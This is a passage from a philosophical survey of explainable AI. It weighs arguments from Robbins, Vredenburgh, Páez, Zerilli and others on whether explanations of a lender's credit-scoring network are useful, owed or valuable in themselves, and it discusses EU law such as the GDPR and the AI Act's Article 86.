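Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, thinks an explanation's usefulness depends on whether anyone can verify the model's output. If a model classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can check with a biopsy, so an explanation that mentions the mole's edges serves no ethical purpose. It may still have epistemic value, because researchers could discover a sign of cancer they hadn't known about and test it, even if the explanation described the model imperfectly. A chess player can likewise learn from an explanation of a computer's move, although the course of the game shows whether the move was good.

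Other outputs can't be checked independently. When a model picks the best candidate for a job, nobody can find out how the rejected candidates would have done, and a hiring committee may reasonably disagree about what "best" means. Robbins puts loan refusals in the same group. In these cases people do need to know which considerations the model used, because they have to evaluate those considerations. But he thinks post hoc methods can't reveal them. A network may combine an address, a name and other details into a stand-in for race that no one would recognise as one, and then nobody can check whether an explanation in familiar terms is accurate. Robbins compares such explanations to asking a second hiring committee to guess why the first one hired somebody, without letting the two committees speak to each other.

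So Robbins gives different reasons for the two kinds of output. In the mole case, something else serves the purpose that understanding would. Understanding does matter for the loan, but the available methods fail to provide it, so he recommends avoiding black boxes wherever interpretability is required. His conclusion is much closer to Rudin's than to Krishnan's.

The mole example is less clear-cut than he suggests. A doctor will probably order a biopsy if the model classifies a mole as cancerous, but not for every mole it classifies as harmless, so an explanation might help catch the cancers it misses. The translation comparison also seems to understate how well counterfactuals can be checked, since the lender can run the network again. It applies better to claims about everything that influenced the network's output.

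In a 2019 article, Robbins had argued that explanations are useful only to people who already know which considerations are acceptable, and that such people could write those considerations into an ordinary program. Buijsman denies this. People can tell whether someone has recognised a cat for the right reasons, but they have never managed to write down rules for recognising cats. The loan officer who objected to counting the hospital bill didn't need such rules either.

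### Contesting and correcting decisions

Buijsman adds several ends to Krishnan's list, including accountability, human control, finding bugs and letting people contest decisions. He discusses the last of these most. If a loan applicant's file contains somebody else's missed payment, access to the file is enough to correct it. But suppose the missed payment is the applicant's own, and the applicant objects that a single lapse in hospital shouldn't outweigh a steady income. The applicant agrees with the lender about the facts but disputes the reasoning. Buijsman argues in 2026 that the applicant then has to know what led to the refusal, which figures about the data or the network's accuracy don't show.

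Buijsman considers one way around this, a procedure proposed by Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer. The applicant suggests a different rule for granting loans, and the system has to show that its own decision is better. Buijsman doubts that this would work for an opaque network, because nobody could say how the two rules differ or why the new one handles the case better.

The need for explanations is less clear when developers want to repair a model. Tesla's software once mistook a full moon for an orange traffic light, and people could guess the cause from the moon's shape and colour without looking inside the network. Buijsman expects subtler mistakes to be harder to diagnose this way. He also admits that a diagnosis may not help much, since developers can often fix a network only by retraining it on different data.

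Buijsman defends explainability, but he concludes that people only need to be able to explain the decision, which they can do with an opaque model if its role is small enough. For example, the lender's network could flag applications with missing documents and leave the officer to decide from the file. The officer's reasons would then be the real reasons for the refusal. So he thinks institutions can sometimes avoid the need to understand a model by giving it a different job, although it is much harder to do without reasons for the decision itself.

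### Explanations without a purpose

If understanding is a means, researchers should be able to say what it is a means to. Freiesleben and König complain that many can't. The typical paper they describe begins by observing that models are black boxes and that people need explanations for trust or debugging. It then presents some theorems and attractive images, and reports that the new method beats its rivals on a benchmark that the method's inventors created. The reader never learns who would use the method or what for. Freiesleben and König advise discarding a technique if nobody can think of a situation in which it would help.

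Stating the purpose of an explanation changes what it should include. If loan applicants want to know how to get approved, a counterfactual shouldn't mention their age, because they can't become younger. But it should mention age if they want to contest a refusal, because age discrimination may be grounds for a complaint. The purpose also determines whether to explain the network's prediction or the borrower's actual default.

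Evaluation changes too. Nobody has an agreed standard for how well a method "explains", so benchmarks for explanation in general have nothing to measure against. More specific purposes supply a standard:

- If a method is for debugging, researchers can study whether it helps developers debug their models.
- If it is for learning about the world, they can simulate data with known properties and see how closely the method recovers them.
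- If it is for advising refused applicants, they can test whether the advice works.

On this view, it makes sense to benchmark methods against each other when they share a purpose. Not every test needs human participants. For example, researchers can compare the speed and accuracy of two methods that estimate the same quantity.

Alpsancar, Buhl and colleagues (2024) agree that explainability is not a value in itself. Their article, *Explanation needs and ethical demands*, sorts the purposes that people usually give into four kinds. The lender might have a use for each, and for most of them it could also try something else:

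| Kind of purpose | The lender's version | What it could try instead |
|---|---|---|
| Functional (developing AI) | Find out why some scores are wrong | Test the network on many known cases |
| Epistemic (research with AI) | Learn why people default | Study borrowers directly |
| Economic (deploying AI) | Keep customers satisfied | Offer faster decisions or cheaper loans |
| Ethical, political or legal (governing AI) | Let applicants contest a refusal | Have an officer decide afresh and give reasons |

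An explanation can serve one of these purposes but not another. For example, a customer may be satisfied with an explanation that is useless for an appeal. In an earlier paper, *Unpacking the Purposes of Explainable AI* (2024), Alpsancar, Matzner and Philippi therefore ask separately when an explanation is ethically obligatory and when somebody would find it helpful. They also disagree with Robbins's 2019 proposal to sort decisions into those that need explanations and those that don't, because the same decision may need an explanation in one setting but not another, depending on who is involved and what they can do about it.

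Neither the typology nor the complaint about purpose-free methods shows that understanding is replaceable. A researcher could name a purpose for every method, as Freiesleben and König ask, and find that some purposes can be achieved only through understanding. Grote holds in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it threatens their ability to work beyond the cases they learned from and the ability of doctors and models to make good decisions together. With purposes named this specifically, researchers can begin to compare explanation methods with other ways of achieving each one.

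### Understanding as an all-purpose means

Someone might accept all of this and still deny that researchers must name a purpose in advance. People save money without knowing what they will spend it on, and this is reasonable because money has many uses. Understanding a model may be similar, since Krishnan and Buijsman between them mention about ten uses for it, and others may turn up later.

Understanding the network could save considerable time. Suppose the lender's developer would need ten weeks to understand it well, and three weeks to build a separate check for each aim, such as a fairness test or an outlier detector. The separate checks would be faster for three aims, at nine weeks, but slower for four, at twelve. Understanding would then be the better choice, even though each check could replace it for one aim. Understanding may also help with aims that nobody has thought of yet, which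 is why Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument about incomplete specifications is relevant here. Krishnan's method takes the ends one at a time, so it leaves out both advantages.

But explanations are less flexible than money, which buys bread as easily as train tickets. The counterfactual that leaves out age, for example, is good for advice but bad for a complaint. The comparison with money works best for someone who understands a model thoroughly. Anyone who has read the four rows of the lender's table can advise the applicant, check for a penalty on clean records and predict every score. People can usually understand only some aspects of a large network, and they need a purpose to decide which. The argument therefore gives developers a reason to seek broad understanding where they can get it with reasonable effort. Since anything useful for many purposes must be useful for at least one, the argument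 gives much less support to an explanation method whose inventors can't name a single use.

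## The view that explanations are owed or valuable in themselves

Suppose other means could serve every purpose of an explanation. Would an institution then do anything wrong by no longer explaining its decisions? To separate this question from the practical ones, imagine two lenders that use the network from the earlier example. They refuse the same applicants, make the same mistakes and offer the same appeal, in which an officer decides afresh and corrects the same errors. The first lender tells an applicant who scored 40 that a clean repayment record would have raised the score to 90. The second sends an applicant with the same score only the refusal. Neither applicant will ever want credit again, so neither has any use for advice about applying next time.

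Anyone who thinks the second applicant has lost something has to say what it is. The loss is hard to identify on Krishnan's view, which values explanations only for the further aims they serve. The test is artificial, since people who know the reason for a refusal are probably better at appealing against it. That advantage is deliberately excluded to see whether an explanation has any value apart from it.

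### Three arguments about dehumanization

Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, accepts that explanations promote fairness, trust and accountability. He thinks they are also valuable in themselves, because unexplainable systems can be dehumanizing. He gives three separate arguments for this, from participation, knowledge and actualization, which Khalili (2023) summarises in *Against the opacity, and for a qualitative understanding, of artificially intelligent technologies*.

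According to the argument from participation, treating people as human beings includes letting them take part in decisions about their lives. They can't do that if nobody can tell them what a decision is based on, so an unexplainable system shuts them out. But if taking part means having an influence, the two applicants are equals, since each filled in a form, each can appeal, and neither had a say in the rule. Colaner's argument depends on the stronger claim that hearing the reasons is itself part of taking part. This is somewhat plausible, since a defendant who doesn't speak the language of the court has missed something even if an interpreter would not have changed the verdict.

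The argument from knowledge starts from the influence AI systems have on people's lives. People who can't find out how a system influences them lack knowledge about their own situation, and Colaner thinks this lack is dehumanizing whatever results from it. The second applicant clearly lacks this knowledge. But the argument still needs a reason why the lack is bad in itself, since people are ignorant of most things that affect them and don't usually mind.

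According to the argument from actualization, people can fully realise themselves only if they take a meaningful part in making decisions, and unexplainable systems prevent this. Of the three arguments, this one gives the weakest support for intrinsic value, because it makes explanation a condition for some other good. A one-sentence explanation about a repayment record also does little to help anyone realise themselves.

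Khalili objects to the idea that explanations are good apart from their use. An explanation that helped terrorists plan an attack would not be good merely because it gave them more knowledge or a larger part in decisions. However, a thing's value for its own sake can depend on conditions or be outweighed by greater harms. The example therefore counts against the claim that explanations are always good, but not against the claim that the applicant's explanation is valuable for its own sake.

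### Pain and respect

The second applicant may be in distress. *Hidden Risks* (Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann, *Minds and Machines*, 2025) calls one kind of distress "hermeneutic harm" and defines it as emotional and psychological pain that comes from a prolonged inability to make sense of an event in one's life. The article relies on psychological research about how people cope with bad events. When people's account of what happened to them conflicts with their general expectations about how things go, they adjust one to fit the other. An applicant who expected a loan and has no idea why the lender refused may be unable to adjust either one.

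One of their invented cases resembles the two-lenders test. A bank refuses a small-business owner a loan and, when she asks why, emails her a huge data file that she can't read. The bank's IT staff go through it with her but can't say how particular parts of her application affected the decision. In another version, a manager explains the refusal clearly, answers her objections and suggests other kinds of credit. She still has no loan and may still think the criteria unfair, but she can make sense of what happened.

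This identifies a real loss, but it makes explanations valuable only as a means of preventing pain. Rebera and colleagues say that people need an account that is coherent and fits their expectations, and that its truth is secondary. Attributing an event to bad luck may be enough. A lender could therefore spare its applicants this harm with a plausible falsehood, and an applicant who isn't troubled by a refusal suffers no hermeneutic harm. Rebera and colleagues take their examples of actual suffering from the families of murder victims, which gives little indication of how often a refused loan has such effects.

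Besides relieving distress, the bank manager shows the owner the bank's respect by taking trouble over her explanation. Rebera and colleagues doubt that AI systems can fully show respect at present, because even the right words may lack sincerity. If the second applicant has lost a sign of respect, that is a loss regardless of how they feel, but it isn't clear that explanation methods would make up for it. A sentence that software adds to every refusal letter shows little respect, and an officer who couldn't explain the score but spent an hour listening to the applicant might show more.

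### People who stop asking

Khalili has an argument of his own, based on virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that asks what makes a good character. It has two premises:

1. Opaque AI technologies suit users who don't care about understanding the decisions that affect their lives.
2. People who don't care about understanding these decisions fail to realise their moral capacity.

It follows that opaque technologies suit people who fail to realise their moral capacity. Khalili supports the first premise by arguing that a technology works reliably only if people behave in ways that let it work. If every refused applicant kept demanding reasons that nobody could give, the second lender's system would soon have trouble working. He bases the second premise on the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who thinks a virtuous person must be disposed to notice and understand what matters morally in a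 situation. Without that disposition, people can't properly practise other virtues such as justice and care.

Khalili's argument concerns systems that help make morally important decisions. He asks for a qualitative understanding of these systems, meaning that people should grasp what using them will do to their lives. He accepts that people can use a car or a screen in good conscience without knowing what goes on inside it.

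A system may suit indifferent people without making anyone indifferent. Khalili believes that opaque systems discourage people from asking, but he supports this with philosophical theories of technology and power rather than observations of users. An applicant who sends the second lender angry letters has kept their moral capacity. The worry seems more realistic for the loan officer, who works with the network every day and may stop wondering about its scores.

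*Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (Brand and Nannini, 2023) also focuses on the person who uses the system. A bank employee who follows a recommendation without knowing the reasons for it can only say that the AI recommended it, and so acts as the system's instrument. Brand and Nannini think moral duties hold between people who could in principle change places and who can give each other reasons. The employee has to understand the recommendation to give the applicant reasons for it. Brand and Nannini place explanation among people's moral duties but describe the value of explanation tools as instrumental. Khalili's argument has the same structure, with good character as the further aim.

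### Whether understanding has final value

A more direct argument is that understanding is worth having for its own sake. The epistemologist Duncan Pritchard argues that understanding is an achievement, a success due to a person's own abilities, and that achievements are valuable for their own sake. Jonathan Kvanvig also argues that understanding has a special value that knowledge lacks. If they are right, the first applicant may have gained something valuable even though it has no use.

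This fits the case badly, because the first applicant has only read a sentence, and the lender did the work. A hobbyist who sent invented applications to the second lender and reconstructed the table of scores would have achieved far more, but nobody thinks the lender owes the hobbyist an explanation. An explanation would even leave the hobbyist less to achieve. Understanding one company's scoring rule also probably has little value of this kind, since it may reveal little beyond a business decision, unlike understanding why people fall into debt.

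Vredenburgh (2022), in *Freedom at Work*, gives a better reason why such understanding might matter to the person concerned. She imagines a society that a reliable oracle has declared just. The society is just because an algorithm now allocates benefits and burdens and administers the laws, but the system is too complex for anyone except the oracle to understand. Vredenburgh expects many readers to feel that something is still wrong.

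Vredenburgh explains this feeling with an idea from Hegel. People can't help taking some attitude to the institutions that shape their lives, whether they endorse them, reject them or simply conform. This attitude should fit what the institutions are really like and rest on reasons people grasp for themselves, not on an oracle's word. Understanding why an institution is just or unjust is therefore part of having the right attitude to it, and not merely a way of acquiring one. She compares this to friendship, where it is better to know if someone is only pretending to be your friend, even if the deception is pleasant.

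Vredenburgh says that such explanations have final value but are not valuable "in and of themselves". Their value depends on the person's relation to their own society. This avoids Khalili's objection about terrorists and explains why the applicant has a better claim to an explanation than the hobbyist.

Her account also gives the best answer to the two-lenders test. The second applicant can't tell whether to accept the refusal as fair or to resent it. Accepting an unfair decision, or resenting a fair one, is a mistake about one's own life even if it has no further consequences. The loss is probably small for a single loan and much larger for someone whose work, housing and benefits all depend on systems like this. The argument relies heavily on a reaction to an imaginary society. Someone could reply that people distrust opaque institutions because real ones are often unjust, and that they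 carry this distrust over to a case where it is misplaced.

Even if Vredenburgh is right, her argument gives limited support to explanation methods. People need what she calls a normative explanation, which tells them why an institution is good or bad, and this usually doesn't require details of how an algorithm produced a result. If bail shouldn't depend on money, a defendant doesn't need to know why the algorithm chose a particular sum. Sometimes a normative explanation does depend on the system's rules. After Indiana automated its welfare system, denials doubled within three years, to more than a million applications. The system labelled any mistake in the paperwork "failure to cooperate", and someone who knows this can see that it served to police poor people. The second lender could make up for much of the applicant's loss by publishing what it counts as a missed payment and why, without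 running an explanation method on anyone's application.

### A right based on what explanations enable

An institution could owe people explanations even if explanations had only instrumental value. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) defends a right to explanations and treats rights as limits on what decision-makers may do. On its account, such a limit must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose no burden that anyone could reasonably refuse to bear.

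Vredenburgh calls this interest "informed self-advocacy". It consists of people's abilities to represent their interests when institutions make rules, to plan their own conduct around those rules, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, has none of these abilities, because nobody tells him what he has done or how the court works. Vredenburgh sees a real-life parallel in Washington, D.C., where schools used a secret and complex model to help decide which teachers to fire, and the fired teachers could find nobody to explain the decision.

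The right applies only to hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid. These include private institutions that distribute goods important to justice, and credit may be one such good in a society where people need it to carry out their plans.

One objection is that people need only evidence of unfairness, not an explanation. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several jobs that required a personality test, and every employer rejected him. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants have no lawyer in the family and won't see what is wrong with a criterion unless someone tells them what it is supposed to measure.

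To keep the burden tolerable, she asks only for the main rules, the reasons for them, and general information about what helps people meet them. Experts would help people use this information free of charge. Disclosing even a simple rule can expose a serious mistake. An Australian system for detecting welfare fraud spread people's yearly income evenly over the year. If somebody earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the rest, the system would assign them $1,000 for every fortnight and flag possible fraud in the months when they truthfully reported no income.

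Although the two-lenders test removes most of what this right is meant to protect, the second lender might still wrong an applicant without leaving them any worse off. People can have a right even in a case where respecting it makes no difference. For example, a guilty defendant has a right to hear the charges even if the verdict is certain, because a court that could omit them whenever it expected no effect would be dangerous to everyone. But if silent lenders with good appeals reliably protect everyone just as well, the right would fail Vredenburgh's second condition as far as accountability is concerned, although people would still need to know the rules to have a say in them.

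In *Explanation and Agency*, Jongepier and Keymolen (2022) argue more broadly that people have a general moral right to an explanation of choices that significantly affect them and that they don't understand. On their view, the second applicant could have a complaint however well the appeals worked.

### Doubts about what people could obtain

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that people have good motives for wanting explanations: to check decisions for fairness, keep control of their lives and notice wider harm to society. But she doubts that the explanations available can satisfy these motives. Suppose a mortgage applicant learns that a short loan history decided the outcome. This helps the applicant plan, but it doesn't show whether the decision was fair. Loan history may count because it indicates responsible borrowing, or only because it correlates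 with wealth.

Taylor raises three problems for a right to explanation:

- It is uncertain whether anyone can reliably find out which factors made the difference in a complex system.
- People sometimes want the reasons behind a decision, but an automated system has no reasons. Asking it for them is like asking a cloud why it rained.
- The right would require far more openness from banks and other institutions than anyone demanded when bank managers made the decisions, so the case for it would have to be very strong.

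The first problem doesn't arise for the lender's small network, since anyone with access can change an input and run it again. The second is serious for people who hope to get reasons out of a model. But the lender chose what the network should predict and which records it should use, and can give its reasons for those choices. Taylor replies that companies often keep such reasons secret, but this is a weak objection to a right that would mainly limit secrecy.

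She proposes judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object to it without knowing how it works. She admits it is unclear how well this would serve all the original motives. The two lenders have identical outcomes, so her approach would judge them equally. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg are also sceptical, arguing that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted, according to MINT Research's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*.

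### Explaining the system to the public

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, thinks officials should explain themselves mainly to the public. She writes about governments, so her argument applies to a private lender only by analogy. She distinguishes five things that an institution could justify:

1. why a particular person received a particular decision
2. why the decision rule is acceptable
3. why the system aims at the target it does
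4. how, and how well, the developers trained it to reach that target
5. how the system affects relations between people and the distribution of benefits and burdens

Explanation methods deal mostly with the first two. Pamuk wants officials to concentrate on the other three, by giving what she calls a system-level justification. The lender would have to say why it predicts repayment rather than whether a loan benefits the borrower, how often its predictions are wrong, and who loses access to credit as a result.

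She also thinks that explaining decisions to individuals can make them more dependent on an institution. Suppose a child protection agency tells parents that they could keep their child if they moved house. The parents can then change the decision, but they have to take the advice on trust, and the agency gains power over how they live. Publishing technical details shifts power to experts, who may have interests of their own, because most people can't interpret the details.

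Pamuk's best example is the algorithm that assigned A-level grades in England after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. Each student might have been given a counterfactual explanation, such as that a better ranking within their school would have raised their grade. That would have been no help once the grades were out, and it would have hidden the pattern of who lost out. In her view, the important thing was that the government explained its aims, including its wish to prevent grade inflation. People could then connect the unequal results to particular choices and hold officials responsible. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned. But students could see their low grades without the government's explanation, so it is hard to tell how much of the anger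 came from the explanation.

Individual and system-level explanations seem to complement each other. An applicant whose file lists somebody else's missed payment won't discover the error from a description of the whole lending system, and the public can't judge that system from thousands of separate letters about missed payments. Vredenburgh's argument about having the right attitude to institutions supports Pamuk's system-level explanations at least as strongly as individual ones.

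### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives some applicants a right to information. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that the law authorises. If a lender relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let applicants obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Recital 71, in the preamble, mentions an explanation of the decision alongside the right to challenge it, but the word "explanation" doesn't appear in Article 22. Taylor notes that lawyers disagree about whether the GDPR creates a right to explanation.

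In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union made the duty more definite. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this wasn't enough for her to understand her score, but the company gave her no further information. A court in Vienna then asked an expert what information the woman needed. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's answer.

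The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, reports that the description must also let people understand which of their personal data the company used. If the company believes the information contains a trade secret, an authority or court must weigh the interests on both sides, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

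These texts treat explanation mainly as a means. Recital 63 says that people have access to their data so that they can check whether the processing is lawful. According to the judgment, the main purpose of information about the logic is to enable people to express their view and contest the decision. But applicants don't have to show that they intend to contest anything, so if the second lender decides by software alone, it has to answer a request even from someone who is merely curious.

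Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the right also covers decisions in which a human takes part, and that the organisation using the system must provide the explanation. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that the Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the duty would apply to a lender even if its officer can overrule the network. Recital 171 says the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, so here too it is a means.

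Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 doesn't appear to have changed this. For lending and the other Annex III uses, the amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter and isn't among the eleven changes listed in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, says that obligations the amendment doesn't specifically address keep their original dates.

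The right may still be hard to use before December 2027. The rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that its network doesn't yet count as high-risk. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* also records a grace period for the separate duty to inform people that such a system is involved. Until that duty applies, refused applicants may not know there is a system to ask about.

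## What a user needs to understand about a model

An applicant and a developer may both say they want to understand the lender's network but want different things. The applicant may only want to know why the score was 40, while the developer may want to know what the network will do with applicants unlike any in the past records. Some of the disagreement about how much understanding matters comes from this ambiguity. Krishnan, for example, gives good reasons to think that people often don't need to know a network's internal steps, but they might still need to know how it behaves.

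### Four things to understand

A person can try to understand one output of a model, its overall behaviour, its internal mechanism, or the part of the world it models. In the lender's case, these correspond to four questions:

- Why did this applicant score 40?
- Which applicants get which scores?
- How does the network compute a score from the inputs?
- Why do some borrowers fail to repay?

The four-row table answers the question about overall behaviour, but not the one about the mechanism. Let $i$ stand for a steady income and $r$ for a clean repayment record, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two different networks could both produce the table:

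$$A = 20 + 20i + 30r + 20\max(0,\ i + r - 1)$$

$$B = 20 + 20i + 30r + 20\,[\,i + r > 1.5\,]$$

The square bracket in $B$ equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose the lender starts accepting applications from people with no credit history and enters $r = 0.5$ for them. If such a person has a steady income, network $A$ gives 65 points and network $B$ gives 55, so the applicant gets the loan under one network but not the other. Nobody could have predicted this from the four rows. The developer could discover it by studying the formulas, or by entering 0.5 and reading the score if they thought to try that value.

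Philosophers call understanding why a single fact holds, such as the score of 40, *understanding-why*. *Objectual understanding* concerns a whole system, such as a subway network, and involves grasping how its parts depend on one another. Understanding why something happens takes more than knowing its cause. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez describes someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth. This person knows why the earth is warming but doesn't understand why, because they can't say what would happen if all human activity stopped or a huge volcano erupted.

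Psychologists also distinguish *functional* from *mechanistic* understanding. Someone with a functional understanding of why an alarm clock beeps knows that its owner wants to wake up at a certain time, while someone with a mechanistic understanding knows that a circuit has connected the buzzer to the battery. A person with a functional understanding of the lender's network knows what it is for and how its scores vary with its inputs.

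Knoks and Raleigh warn in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation* that writers often switch between explaining a network and using it to explain the world, sometimes within a single paper. The word "model" adds to the confusion because it can refer to the network, which models borrowers, or to a surrogate, which models the network.

### Understanding the whole model through a simpler one

Páez thinks that researchers who settle for functional understanding aim too low. He argues that people understand a decision only if they can say what the model would have done in other circumstances. Changing an input and watching the output gives them a few separate results, which are a weak basis for generalising. To say reliably what the model would have done, they need to know how it works as a whole. Understanding one decision therefore requires some objectual understanding of the model.

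Páez says that people who don't understand a model trust it as they would an oracle. They can't tell whether the patterns it has learned will continue to hold or only fit past data. They also can't work out who is to blame if an unexpected decision harms someone. He makes an exception for film and book recommendations, where looking for the mechanism isn't worth the effort.

Páez recommends giving people this understanding through surrogates, such as small decision trees that imitate the network. He accepts that a surrogate is never quite accurate. A subway map distorts the distances between stations, which makes it easier to use, but it has to show the right lines, stations and intersections. Similarly, a good surrogate should match the network closely enough, come with information about where it fails, and be easy for its users to understand.

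Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, sets two conditions for understanding a model:

1. The person recognises the model's main features and how they combine to produce its outputs.
2. The person can connect those features and outputs with things they know about in the real world.

One of his examples is a decision tree that imitates a larger model for predicting diabetes. Patients can see from the tree that lower cholesterol combined with less smoking makes a considerable difference to their predicted risk. They can also see that their age matters, though they can't change it.

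This proposal's weak point is that a surrogate usually learns from the network's inputs and outputs too. Páez acknowledges that surrogates contain no information about the steps the network takes to compute its scores. If so, what he calls objectual understanding seems to be functional understanding of more cases. A developer who tries all four kinds of applicant by hand learns more about the lender's network than anyone could from the additive surrogate, which gets every score wrong by five points.

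Páez could reply that nobody can try every input to a realistic credit model, so people need a summary. That is a good reason to use surrogates. But a summary helps only if it is accurate in the cases where people rely on it, and a person who has seen only the summary can't check whether it is.

### Explanations that are false in detail

The philosopher Will Fleisher has a more general defence of inaccurate explanations. As Knoks and Raleigh summarise his view, a person understands why something is so if they grasp an explanation of it, which requires accepting its information about the relevant causal patterns and being able to use it. Scientists often gain such understanding from idealized models, which describe their subject as simpler than it is. The ideal gas law, for example, treats gas molecules as if they exerted no forces on one another, but students can still use it to understand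 why a sealed container of gas may burst when heated. Fleisher thinks explanation methods such as LIME can help people in the same way, even though their simple models sometimes disagree with the network.

The lender's additive surrogate is an idealization of this kind, because it treats each feature as if it counted the same whether or not the other was present. A loan officer can still learn from it that both features raise the score, that the record counts for more, and that neither is enough for a loan without the other.

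Suppose the lender then lowers the passing score from 60 to 55. The surrogate gives 55 points to an applicant with a clean record and no steady income, so the officer expects a loan. But the network gives that applicant 50 points, so the lender refuses the loan. The surrogate's error is the same as before, but now it misleads the officer.

Knoks and Raleigh agree with Fleisher that a simplified model can give people some genuine understanding of a network, but they object that nobody has a good way to tell a useful simplification from a misleading one. A physicist who models a gas without the forces between molecules knows what the model leaves out and roughly when that will matter. Researchers don't know how a deep network turns inputs into outputs, so they can't tell what a simplified model of it leaves out. They can compare the two on a sample of inputs, but good agreement there may not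 extend to unusual cases.

Durán is more pessimistic. He compares typical post hoc explanations to Ptolemy's earth-centred model, which reproduces the apparent backward motion of planets such as Mars but gives the wrong reason for it. The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't count equally against every use of a surrogate, since Ptolemy's model could still help someone find Mars in the night sky.

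This suggests a partial answer to Knoks and Raleigh. A simplification is good enough for a person if correcting its errors wouldn't change the answers to that person's questions. The philosopher Catherine Elgin, whom Páez follows, calls such models "true enough" and says a model may be true enough for one purpose but not another. To apply this test, someone with access to the network has to check the answers to a list of questions. The officer's surrogate passes for questions about loans at a threshold of 60, but fails for some questions about what would happen at 55. For a large network, the test still leaves a risk, because nobody can check every case that might matter.

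### Explaining decisions by beliefs and goals

People rarely describe mechanisms when they explain their own decisions. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, imagines a council that bans tall buildings. Residents would learn much more from hearing that the council wants to protect the area's recreational facilities, and believes the ban is necessary to do so, than from seeing scans of its members' brains taken during the debate. Zerilli thinks explanations like this, in terms of goals and beliefs, are often enough for judging a network's decisions.

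Zerilli relies on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. People who play chess against a computer do this when they assume that it knows the rules and wants to win, which lets them narrow down its next move much faster than studying its program would. Zerilli uses "belief" for whatever plays the same part in predicting a machine as a belief plays in predicting a person, and he doesn't claim that machines literally have beliefs.

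On this account, the "beliefs" of a network that scores prisoners for parole are the facts in a prisoner's file and the generalisations it learned in training. In Zerilli's invented example, the network rates people over 21 as high risk if their offence is above 8 out of 10 in seriousness. If it had learned only this and a few similar rules, anyone could predict a low score for a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 7.

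In Zerilli's view, an explanation that is short enough to grasp and predicts the system's behaviour usually lets people assess whether a decision is justified. Prediction alone isn't enough, because someone could predict the system perfectly by running a copy of it and still have no idea why it acts as it does.

One of his cases is a network that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the picture, because the wolves in its training images usually stood in snow. Once people learn that the network relies on snow, they can reject its reasoning without knowing anything about its layers, though they do need to know something about wolves. Likewise, a loan officer needs to know about lending to judge whether one missed payment is a good reason to refuse a loan.

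Saying that a network has beliefs may lead people to expect too much consistency from it. We assume that a colleague who believes something today will apply it to the next case. Zerilli concedes that a belief attributed to a network to explain one decision may hold only for similar inputs, and may even conflict with the beliefs that explain its other decisions. Peters's point about human reasons gives another cause for concern, since a loan officer who states a reason is under some pressure to stick to it later, while a network isn't.

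Zerilli also allows that an explanation that doesn't mention beliefs can be just as good if it is brief and predicts well. So talking about beliefs and goals may make an explanation easier to follow, but the case for accepting it depends on its brevity and predictive accuracy. An explanation with both can still leave out something important. Zerilli discusses a problem raised by Rudin, in which an explanation cites race although the model doesn't use it. He considers such an explanation partly misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores well. However, it would be a poor basis for a regulator's finding that the developers had used race as an input.

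### Understanding the world as well as the model

Zerilli accepts that people sometimes need more than this kind of explanation, such as when a system malfunctions or when they don't know how to interpret a correlation. A medical system might find that pneumonia patients with asthma recover unusually well. This is probably because doctors treat them more aggressively, but a person could understand the system thoroughly without discovering that.

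In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) asks how much scientists need to understand a model to learn about the world from it. She argues that opacity matters less than *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to what it represents.

She illustrates this with a very simple model from 1971 by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two types of coin on a checkerboard stand for two groups of people, and the empty squares stand for vacant houses. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other type, it moves to the nearest empty square. This repeats until no coin has to move. The board ends up segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay where only 30% of its neighbours are of its own type.

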